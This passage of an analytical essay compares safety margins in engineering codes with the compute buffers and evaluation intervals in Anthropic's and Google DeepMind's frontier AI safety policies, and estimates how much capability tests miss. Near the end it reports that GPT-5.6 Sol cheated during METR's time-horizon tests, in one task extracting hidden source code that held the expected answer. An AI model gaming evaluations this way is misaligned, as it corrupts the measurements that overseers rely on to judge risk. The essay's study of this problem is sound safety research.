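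House construction was changing too. Buyers wanted a "Mediterranean" look, with smooth plaster walls, balconies and parapets but no eaves. Builders covered timber frames with monolithic cladding, a continuous skin of coated panels or plaster that was supposed to keep all the water out. By about 2000, 41% of new dwellings had it. The timber inside was now usually kiln-dried, with no preservative to slow decay.

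Water got in between cladding panels and where the panels met windows, balconies and handrails. Builders had often skimped on flashings, the strips that direct water away from a joint, and sometimes left them out. The cladding then trapped the water against the frame. The inquiry found large parts of frames that had rotted within two years of construction, and warned that some balconies could collapse.

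Older houses had leaked too. According to Hunn and colleagues, traditional construction allowed for some water getting through, and gave it a way to drain and dry. This gave the houses a margin against leaks, though probably few builders thought of it as one. Builders who switched to sealed walls removed this margin and relied on every joint staying watertight while the timber shrank and the building moved. Companies that built many houses to standard designs, with details they had used for years, generally avoided the problem.

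### How many houses, and how much money

In 2002 nobody knew how many houses were leaking. A survey company's inspections of 287 houses for prospective buyers suggested that about 60% let in too much water, but critics thought the sample unrepresentative. The inquiry roughly estimated that apartment repairs would cost NZ$120–240 million over ten years, assuming that builders put monolithic cladding on 1,200 to 2,400 apartments a year and that half of these would need repairs at $20,000 each. Some people told the inquiry that this was too high, while the press was suggesting more than $1 billion.

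*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a later PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of $11.3 billion for the total liability. This is at least 47 times the inquiry's estimate, though the PricewaterhouseCoopers figure wasn't limited to apartments. The highest later estimates reached $33 billion, assuming that 110,000 dwellings would cost an average of $300,000 each to repair or replace.

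The damage was hidden inside walls, and owners feared that speaking up would lower the value of their homes. Most lawsuits ended in settlements, many of them confidential, so other builders and officials couldn't learn from them. British boiler insurers had sent engineers inside the boilers and kept records of what they found, but no one was doing this for New Zealand's walls.

### What the inquiry found, and who was accountable

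Hunn and his colleagues found several causes: falling trade skills, pressure to cut costs, weak inspection, and manufacturers who thought about their own product instead of the whole wall. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and people in the industry complained that nobody took overall responsibility any more. An inquiry member later wrote in the NZ Herald that building sites had lost much of their independent supervision in the 1980s, when owners stopped employing clerks of works to oversee the work. Much of the responsibility passed to inspectors he called "overworked, underpaid and undereducated".

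The inquiry considered the Act "fundamentally sound" but thought parts of it had probably contributed to the leaks. The Act put too little emphasis on shelter, and the code did not properly connect its clauses on moisture and durability. The government relied too much on market forces and self-regulation. The system for accrediting new products had failed. The Approved Documents gave less detail and fewer performance criteria for keeping water out than for structural strength.

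The inquiry therefore asked for more prescription within the performance-based system. It recommended more detailed acceptable solutions and verification methods for moisture and durability, and clearer criteria for when an inspector could be "satisfied on reasonable grounds". It also supported the Authority's plan to exclude face-sealed cladding from the acceptable solutions in high-risk areas.

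*Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) examines regulation by results or by management systems in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. It finds gaps in accountability at several levels. These gaps can undermine regulation and may allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. New Zealand had several such gaps. A developer could dissolve its company after finishing a project, leaving owners with no company to claim from. Owners could sue a council for careless inspection, but only within ten years of the work, and such cases were slow and expensive.

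The national regulator was also weak. The inquiry, as quoted by the journalist Laxon, says that the Building Industry Authority lacked sufficient authority and "needs teeth". According to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, the Authority's chairman apologised for not telling the minister about the leaks until April 2002, but said that any earlier information would have been anecdotal. That may be true, but a regulator that waits for firm data needs a way to collect it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies this as a general weakness of the system, in which local authorities applied the code but sent little information back, and it was unclear who had to find and analyse failures.

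### Did the principle fail, or only the inspection?

George Hawkins, the minister responsible, defended the code in Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002). He said that no building built in compliance with it had been found to leak, and that the problem was determining when buildings complied.

The first part of this defence is nearly true by definition. A house that lets in enough water to rot its frame has probably not met the code's performance requirements, even if it was certified, so almost no leaking house could count as evidence against the code. When something built exactly to a prescriptive code fails, as the approved joints did at Northridge, the code's writers know that an instruction was wrong.

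The performance principle has better evidence behind it. According to the inquiry, the same Act produced good results for fire protection and energy efficiency, and most people it interviewed did not want the old rules back. Similar cladding leaked overseas, so New Zealand's Act can't be the whole explanation for the leaks. More than half of 800 condominium complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 reportedly had leaks. Vancouver stopped most construction with one such type of cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina required a drainage system behind it from 1997. New Zealand could have learned from both several years before its own inquiry.

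However, the minister's distinction between the code and the work of determining compliance is too sharp, because a performance-based code consists largely of that work. An inspector in 1995 could compare a wall with an approved drawing, but the code also required inspectors to judge whether an unfamiliar sealed wall would stay dry for decades, and they lacked the means to do that. Inspection was poor, and more frequent visits would have caught missing flashings, but they wouldn't have shown how much water a correctly built wall could take in before it rotted.

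*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* says that New Zealand's original system "demonstrably failed", and that the government replaced it in 2004 with one that was still performance-based but more conservative. The reform did not end the leaks. In 2020 the building research organisation BRANZ reported that several recent studies had found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old. Industry feedback suggested that some industry practices undermine building quality.

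Engineers using ASCE 41 rejected steel frames that were probably safe, and New Zealand's inspectors approved houses that later rotted. In both cases the stated target was reasonable, but the method for deciding whether a building met it was flawed. Engineers can correct ASCE 41 because they can compare its predictions with tests and with earthquake-damaged buildings. New Zealand had no comparable check on sealed walls until enough of them had failed.

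The AI Office's position under the European code of practice for AI is closer to the New Zealand inspector's. It has to judge whether a developer's margin is "appropriate" without an approved margin to compare it with or a record of how earlier margins performed. Developers face the same difficulty when they replace a fixed number in their own policies with a judgment supported by argument.

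## Fixed numeric buffers in AI developers' safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, with a buffer so that the tests would trigger well before a model became dangerous. Google DeepMind published similar numbers in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies committed at a summit in Seoul to test for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released detailed policies before then. Anthropic dropped its buffer in October 2024 and its fourfold interval in February 2026.

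### Anthropic's first numbers

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that a program would need to do to survive and copy itself without human help. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

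A model could cross the capability threshold between two tests, because developers train in large steps and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned for the tests to trigger below the level of real concern, and aimed to set this safety buffer at 6x effective compute.

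The policy's only reason for the size of the buffer was that 6x is larger than 4x, so training could continue safely while evaluators worked. It gave no reason for testing every 4x instead of every 3x or 5x, and cited no data for the 4x or 6x figure. According to the policy, more dangerous levels might need a test every 2x or a larger buffer.

The 6x buffer also limited how cautious the tests could be. If a test triggered and further analysis showed that the model was much more than 6x below the threshold, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and continue training. A boiler code's factor of five, by contrast, is only a minimum, so a manufacturer may use thicker plate.

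### How much of a 6x buffer is left over

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, the warning test should trigger at 100 units. In the worst case:

1. Evaluators test the model at 99 units, and the test doesn't trigger.
2. The next test is due at 4 × 99 = 396 units. This time it triggers.
3. The threshold is now only 600/396, or about 1.5 times, away.

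The testing interval can therefore use up a factor of 4, which leaves 6/4 = 1.5 for everything else, including the effective compute added while testing is under way. If a training run adds effective compute at a steady rate and takes 60 days to reach 396 units, it will reach 600 about 31 days later. Anthropic's later policy allows about a month for testing and the decision that follows, which in this example would use up nearly all of the remaining margin.

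Anthropic also relied on the buffer to help cover the difference between a model tested in the middle of training and the finished version, which may do better once it has had all its fine-tuning. It expected that, with the buffer, it would rarely have to withdraw a released model if someone discovered abilities that its tests had missed. But it acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

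Ability also grows through better fine-tuning and tools, without any new training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) informally estimates this gain at 3x a year, which is about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. In the example, three months of such gains would reduce the 1.5x to 1.14x. (Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included improvements in fine-tuning, so the 4x may already cover some of this.)

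The example also depends on the test triggering at 100 units. If it triggers at 200, the true buffer is 3x. Evaluators could then test at 199 units, see no warning, and run the next test at 796, well past the threshold. To place the test correctly, Anthropic needed to know how much effective compute it would take to train a dangerous model, but nobody had trained one, and Anthropic's evaluation protocol includes no method for determining the amount.

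### Google DeepMind's 6x

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. One was the ability to carry out automatic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. The company aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew 6x and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a 6x increase meant a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

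Google DeepMind had to choose early-warning evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Passing a test was therefore a warning sign. If a model passed before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests.

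When the interval and the buffer are both 6x, the worst case leaves no margin, because a model just short of the warning point at one test could reach the critical level by the next. This table compares different combinations, using Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year for gains after training. A figure below 1 means the model has already passed the threshold when the test triggers.

| Tests every | Buffer | Left over | Left over after 3 months of other gains | Left over after 6 months of other gains |
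|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2x | 6x | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 4x | 6x | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6x | 6x | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

As Google DeepMind words it, 6x is the minimum margin of warning a test should give, so its actual tests could have triggered earlier. But its definition treats a 6x increase in compute and three months of fine-tuning as alternatives, and a model can gain from both at once.

The forum post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objects that the testing schedule was "an 'aim,' not a commitment". Google DeepMind had described the framework as exploratory and based on preliminary research, and listed better elicitation among the work still to do. It hoped to put the framework into practice by early 2025.

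### Anthropic keeps the interval and drops the buffer

In its 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the 4x interval and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Testing began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had tested thoroughly, meaning either a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect.

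The developer moved from testing every three months to every six because frequent tests had taken priority over more thorough ones and better methods. That reason is sensible, but if fine-tuning and tools improved models by 3x a year, six months of progress would not have fitted within the old 6x buffer. A model could gain 1.7x from fine-tuning and tools on top of 4x from compute, or almost 7x between tests. At 2x a year, the total would be about 5.7x, just within the buffer. Whether 6x was adequate therefore depended on an informal estimate of that yearly rate.

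Anthropic removed the 6x buffer altogether because a year of testing had not shown how large it should be. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the exact buffer needed between current models and a threshold, although it still aimed to set such a number. ASME, by contrast, lowered the factor in its 1968 vessel rules after designers had learned to work out stresses that the old factor had covered without calculation.

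Instead of a buffer, Anthropic now required a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had to cover:

- the most likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause serious harm;
- test results, with an explanation of why the model failed;
- evidence that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources couldn't get useful help from the model;
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

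The third item replaced a numeric threshold from 2023, when Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if further work could make it dangerous for less than 1% of the cost of training it. The fourth item covers growth between tests, which the 6x buffer had been meant to cover.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold. Uncertainty alone could therefore trigger the safeguards, but how strict the rule is depends on how much evidence those two people demand.

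Anthropic also kept one early warning based on the tasks a model could do. A model would reach the threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic would start to prepare once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic didn't estimate how much effective compute separated the two levels.

### Critics and a reply from Anthropic

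*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outsider's forum post about the 2024 version, points out that under the new schedule Anthropic had promised only to do the preliminary check "routinely". If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, more than seven months could pass between full assessments. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. The critic accepted that this was the intention but wanted a commitment that outsiders could state plainly.

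According to another participant in the discussion, Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late under the old three-month rule, presumably because nobody could predict how long thorough tests would take. Three days hardly matter for safety, but the calendar rule was precise enough for people to notice the delay. Nobody outside the company could have seen a similar overrun in effective compute.

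The critic thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but argued that when models are closer to a dangerous level, a developer should test the final model before release instead of relying on recent tests and a buffer. The critic conceded that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

The critic also didn't believe Anthropic's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In its test report on Claude 3, the company had said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. The employee conceded that the tests had missed a significant amount, but said the model was far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter. The critic agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken the model over a threshold. Both were relying on a margin, but neither said how large it was. An unquantified margin is good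 enough for a clearly weak model, but it gets harder to defend as models approach the threshold.

The early-warning tests also had a problem. In 2023 Anthropic defined its autonomy threshold as success at half of the tasks. One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noticed that the company later used its five sample tasks as the warning test, although they seemed about as hard as the tasks that defined the threshold. If so, a model at the threshold would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five. The participant thought the lenient pass mark, one success in ten tries, might have been meant to make the test more cautious. Even so, such a test does not appear to provide a 6x buffer.

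A critic from the group SaferAI called the whole revision weaker and vaguer. The post's author agreed that it was vaguer but replied that the first version had not been very precise either. He thought the new procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that a more ambitious one would have included strong outside auditing. He later accepted that fixing particular safeguards years in advance could waste effort, and that broader commitments were better as long as outsiders audited them.

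### Risk Reports instead of test intervals

Anthropic's changelog lists no further change to the test schedule until February 2026, when the company rewrote the whole policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the most significant update so far. The table shows each number across the main versions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Since February 2026 |
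|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4x | 4x | No number |
| Time between tests | 3 months | 6 months | No fixed test interval; a Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| Buffer below the threshold | 6x | Argued case | Argued risk assessment |
| Effort to bring out a model's ability | Up to 1% of training cost | Enough to match realistic attackers | No number |

A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company must also publish an analysis outside the regular schedule when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy attaches no number to this phrase, whereas the 2024 version defined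 the similar phrase "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of finetuning and other methods of eliciting capabilities.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the tests couldn't establish whether they had passed it. In biology, the models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

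This experience is evidence against the old buffer as well as the thresholds. A buffer of 6x with tests every 4x leaves only a short period for testing near the threshold, which is not enough for a study that takes longer than the gap between two models. The experience also supports the 2024 rule on uncertainty. Anthropic reports that it introduced the stricter safeguards in unclear cases without waiting for proof, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

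Anthropic's other reasons concerned what it should do when a model reaches a threshold, and they would apply equally if it could measure a 6x buffer perfectly. Governments had moved slowly, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and a developer that paused by itself might leave AI development to less careful competitors.

Anthropic still uses numbers to define one of its thresholds. AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If effective compute normally grows 9x in a year, it would grow 81x in a year at double the rate. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult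 to put into practice. It suggests that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible, which would bring back a kind of buffer.

Google DeepMind's policy has also come to rely more on judgment. Version 2.0, from February 2025, used an "alert threshold" to flag models for further assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) then described broader assessments that build on the early-warning tests and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

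The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no number for its safety margin, but the margin has to cover more than growth between tests, which Anthropic used to justify its 6x buffer. A developer that allowed 4x for growth and 2x for abilities its tests missed would need a margin of 8x before allowing for attempts to get round the safeguards. Another developer could defend a much smaller figure, or describe its margin in words, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each margin was appropriate. METR's template for company policies, which links to the code, has a separate heading for safety margins.

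### Who chose the numbers, and who could check them

ASME's committee left no known calculation for its factor of five, and the AI developers' buffers also lack a derivation. The evidence behind the ASME factor and the means of checking it were very different from those for the AI buffers.

| Number | Who chose it | Recorded basis | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME's factor of five (1914 code) | Volunteers from manufacturers, users, government agencies and other groups | Earlier rules with the same factor; almost fifty years of insurers' inspections to draw on | State, city and insurance inspectors |
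| Anthropic's 4x and 6x (2023) | Anthropic, with advice from the testing group ARC Evals, now METR | The buffer had to be larger than the interval | Anthropic's staff, who reported to its board and an oversight trust |
| Google DeepMind's 6x (2024) | Google DeepMind, with help from METR | "Preliminary research" | Google DeepMind, which was still exploring a role for outsiders |

A boiler inspector could measure the plate and work out whether it met the rule, as French engineers could under the 1828 formula. To check a 6x buffer, an outsider would need the model, the company's measure of effective compute, and evidence of where the threshold lay. The company could supply the model and the measure, but it had only its own estimate of the threshold.

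In 2024 Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could find that a test was late, but would have no reason to ask whether a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets outside reviewers judge the reasoning in a Risk Report and publish their disagreements. The company has to commission a review only if the oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that have passed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. An outside assessment of the latest version of Google DeepMind's policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment, with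 limited accountability to anyone outside.

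## How much capability tests miss, and what margin that would imply

To calculate a capability margin, a developer has to know how much tests usually underestimate a model's ability and how widely that amount varies. For steel beams, Galambos had more than 20,000 measurements of yield strength. Nobody has a comparable record for AI tests, but researchers have measured many of the gains from better elicitation, and a code writer would have to start from those measurements.

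### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a reading test aren't the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains on different tests into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
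2. Add an enhancement, such as a web browser or a better prompt, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that would bring a model without the enhancement to the second score.
4. The gain is C′/C.

They ran no experiments and took their figures from published papers. One paper covered a model that picks the best of several solutions to a maths problem. When people marked every step of the practice solutions used to train it, instead of only the final answers, the maths score rose by 8 points. Using about 200 times more training computation raised the score by 20 points. If the score rises with the logarithm of computation, an 8-point gain would take 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8, times the computation.

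The review covered tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most enhancements were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training computation, so people with far less money than the developer could apply it. The same enhancement could be worth a lot on one test and nothing on another:

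| Enhancement | Largest gain | Gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | Over 7x on question answering, none on translation |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on one benchmark | About 2x on two others |
| Looking up similar text | 43x on one dataset | 8x to 17x on another, almost none on two more |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | Over 67x on the two hardest benchmarks | About 5x on two easier ones |
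| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900x on following instructions | None on many language tests |

The largest figures are the least reliable. A compute-equivalent gain can be huge because the enhancement helps a lot, or because extra training hardly helps on that test. One way of calculating the gain from the scientific papers, combined with a vote among several answers, gives 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their method does well. For some tasks the measure is meaningless, because a model without tools can't do them however long it trains.

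A more basic problem for a code writer is that these gains compare an enhanced model with a bare one. A tester who already gives the model tools and good prompts has found most of that gain, so the margin has to cover only what the tester didn't try. The 2023 figures show how much a careless test could miss but are little help in estimating what a careful test would miss.

Later estimates are similar. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a gain of around 10x from the first models trained to reason at length, based on three science and maths benchmarks. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that found gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training computation. That range is so close to the 2023 review's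 that it may not be independent evidence.

### What a larger budget adds

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, reports that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. A run at the larger budget cost about $10 on average.

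McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at other subjects as well. These are their results for six models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
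| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread between models is nearly as large as the average gain. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large.

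Letting the models submit more than one answer also raised their scores, by a factor of 1.11 to 1.71 depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points if the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9 points if it didn't. Whether a margin should include the larger gain depends on the kind of danger. Someone breaking into a computer network finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone following a laboratory procedure may wait weeks for a result.

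Other studies have found the same unevenness. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares three models on one set of hacking tasks, with and without a limit of 80 cents a task. Removing the limit added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which stayed under the limit on most of the tasks it could solve. More spending did not meaningfully improve results on defensive security work. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, longer reasoning helped more with logic than with world knowledge. Moving GPT-5.4 Pro up to the highest reasoning setting made no measurable difference.

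AISI's time horizon can serve as the scale for a margin of the form T/M, which none of these percentages can. The 80% horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The low-budget tests therefore understated the horizon by a factor of 6 or 7. At AISI's earlier estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months, a factor of 7 corresponds to about 13 months of progress.

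The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since in May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite took a person 12 hours. The newest models already completed nearly all the longest tasks at the lower budget, so the suite could not measure the limit of their ability.

A tester who knows about this gap can remove most of it by running the test with 50 million tokens, rather than building a factor of 7 into the margin. Some of the gap remains, because the success rates of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. The margin would then have to cover larger token budgets, and tools and methods that nobody has tried.

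### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. It scores higher if it finishes in fewer moves. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave OpenAI's new model two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long histories. Its best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result with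 the Standard one.

This test missed a great deal of ability that the model already had. A laboratory that used only the Standard harness would have reported 62.7% and could not have seen from its own data how much higher the score could go. Raising the reasoning setting wasn't an option either, because the 62.7% came from the highest one.

But the two scores don't give a value for M. The second score is 1.6 times the first, while the shortfall from a perfect score fell by a factor of 373, from 37.3 points to 0.1. Neither ratio is the model's "true" improvement, and nobody has measured how much extra training would have produced the same result in the Standard harness. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to show further ability.

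The same kind of change had a different effect on an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it used a different set of games from Astra's. Still, the cause was public knowledge more than a month before Astra's launch. A tester who had read the post would have tried the settings, so careful elicitation can close this gap.

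ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which tests every company's model under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. For a safety threshold, though, a fair comparison between companies matters less than the most an attacker could get out of the model, and measuring that requires the harness in which each model does best.

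### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR scored the same runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
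|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, but the model did the same things in all three cases and only the scoring changed, so the usual method didn't necessarily miss a factor of 24. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. The usual rule counts such attempts as failures, so its figure may be too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with long tasks it never did, so that figure is almost certainly too high for software engineering.

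For computer attacks, the cheating is more informative. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* argues that in security tests cheating and competence come from "the same underlying capability", since both consist of finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. A model that breaks into the test's own files has demonstrated something about its ability to break into files. The result still doesn't convert into hours on METR's scale. (*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) is about the design of security benchmarks in general, not about METR's test.)

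METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not meet OpenAI's threshold for dangerous self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Suppose a developer had set the threshold at 50-hour tasks with a margin of 5, so safeguards begin at 10 hours. The usual score of 11.3 hours would just trigger them, and the other two scores would exceed the 50-hour threshold. The bottom of the usual interval, 5 hours, would not trigger them. The developer would have to write down how to score cheating before choosing the margin, because otherwise the choice of scoring rule could change the result by more than the margin does.

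Ordinary measurement error is also large. METR had earlier estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An equally imprecise test of a steel bar would estimate its breaking load at 50 kN, with a range from 23 to 108 kN.

### A margin from the LRFD formula

The following calculation is an illustration. No developer or evaluator has adopted it, and the inputs are assumptions.

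Let the missed gain be the factor by which a model's actual ability, on a scale of training compute, exceeds what the test brought out. Suppose its median is 5x, and that its logarithm has a normal distribution. Let s be the scatter factor, so that about two thirds of models have a missed gain between 5/s and 5 × s. As for the steel beam, β counts standard deviations on a scale of ratios, here between the median missed gain and the margin M:

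β = ln(M/5) / ln s

Solving for the margin gives M = 5 × s<sup>β</sup>. With β = 2 and s = 2, the margin is 5 × 2², or 20. The next table also shows the time each margin would represent if the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year.

| β | Chance that the test missed more than the margin | Margin if s = 2 | Margin if s = 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 20x (1.9 years) | 80x (2.7 years) |
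| 3 | 1 in 740 | 40x (2.3 years) | 320x (3.6 years) |

If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of compute, safeguards would begin at 30 units with a 20x margin and at 7.5 units with an 80x margin. With the 20x margin, safeguards would begin almost two years before a model reaches 600 units. On these assumptions, the gain that tests miss would alone exceed the 6x buffer that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used in about 40% of cases.

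The margin is more sensitive to the scatter, s, than to the median, and the evidence for s is the weakest. Doubling the median from 5x to 10x doubles every margin in the table, while doubling s from 2 to 4 multiplies the margin by 4 at β = 2 and by 8 at β = 3.

The 2023 review gives usable summary figures for thirteen of the enhancements. Taking the lower figure where there are two, and treating "more than 20x" as 20x, gives a rough median of 10x and a scatter factor, s, of about 2. The scatter for a single enhancement across different tests is larger. It is about 3.7 for the tools in the first table, 4.4 for solved examples in the prompt, and 16 for fine-tuning on scientific papers, where the review's estimates run from 5x to 1,700x. With s = 16, the margin at β = 2 would be 1,280x, or more than four years of growth.

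So s = 2 may suit a developer estimating how much a typical new technique would add, but one estimating how much it would add on a particular dangerous task should probably use 4 or more. These figures all measure gains over a bare model and come from papers that chose their own tests, so they aren't enough to determine the right s for a well-tested model in 2026.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The developer is unsure of the threshold as well as the model, so treating the threshold as exact makes the margin too small. If the threshold has a scatter factor of 3 and the missed gain has a scatter factor of 2, the combined factor is about 3.7, and the margin at β = 2 rises from 20x to about 67x.

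#### Independent gains

A test may miss gains from tools, from fine-tuning and from a larger budget. Suppose each gain has a median of about 1.7x, for a combined median of about 5x, and a scatter factor of 2. If the three are independent, a large miss in one is usually offset by a small miss in another, so the combined scatter factor is 3.3 and the margin at β = 2 is 55x. If they are perfectly correlated, the combined scatter factor is 8 and the margin is 320x.

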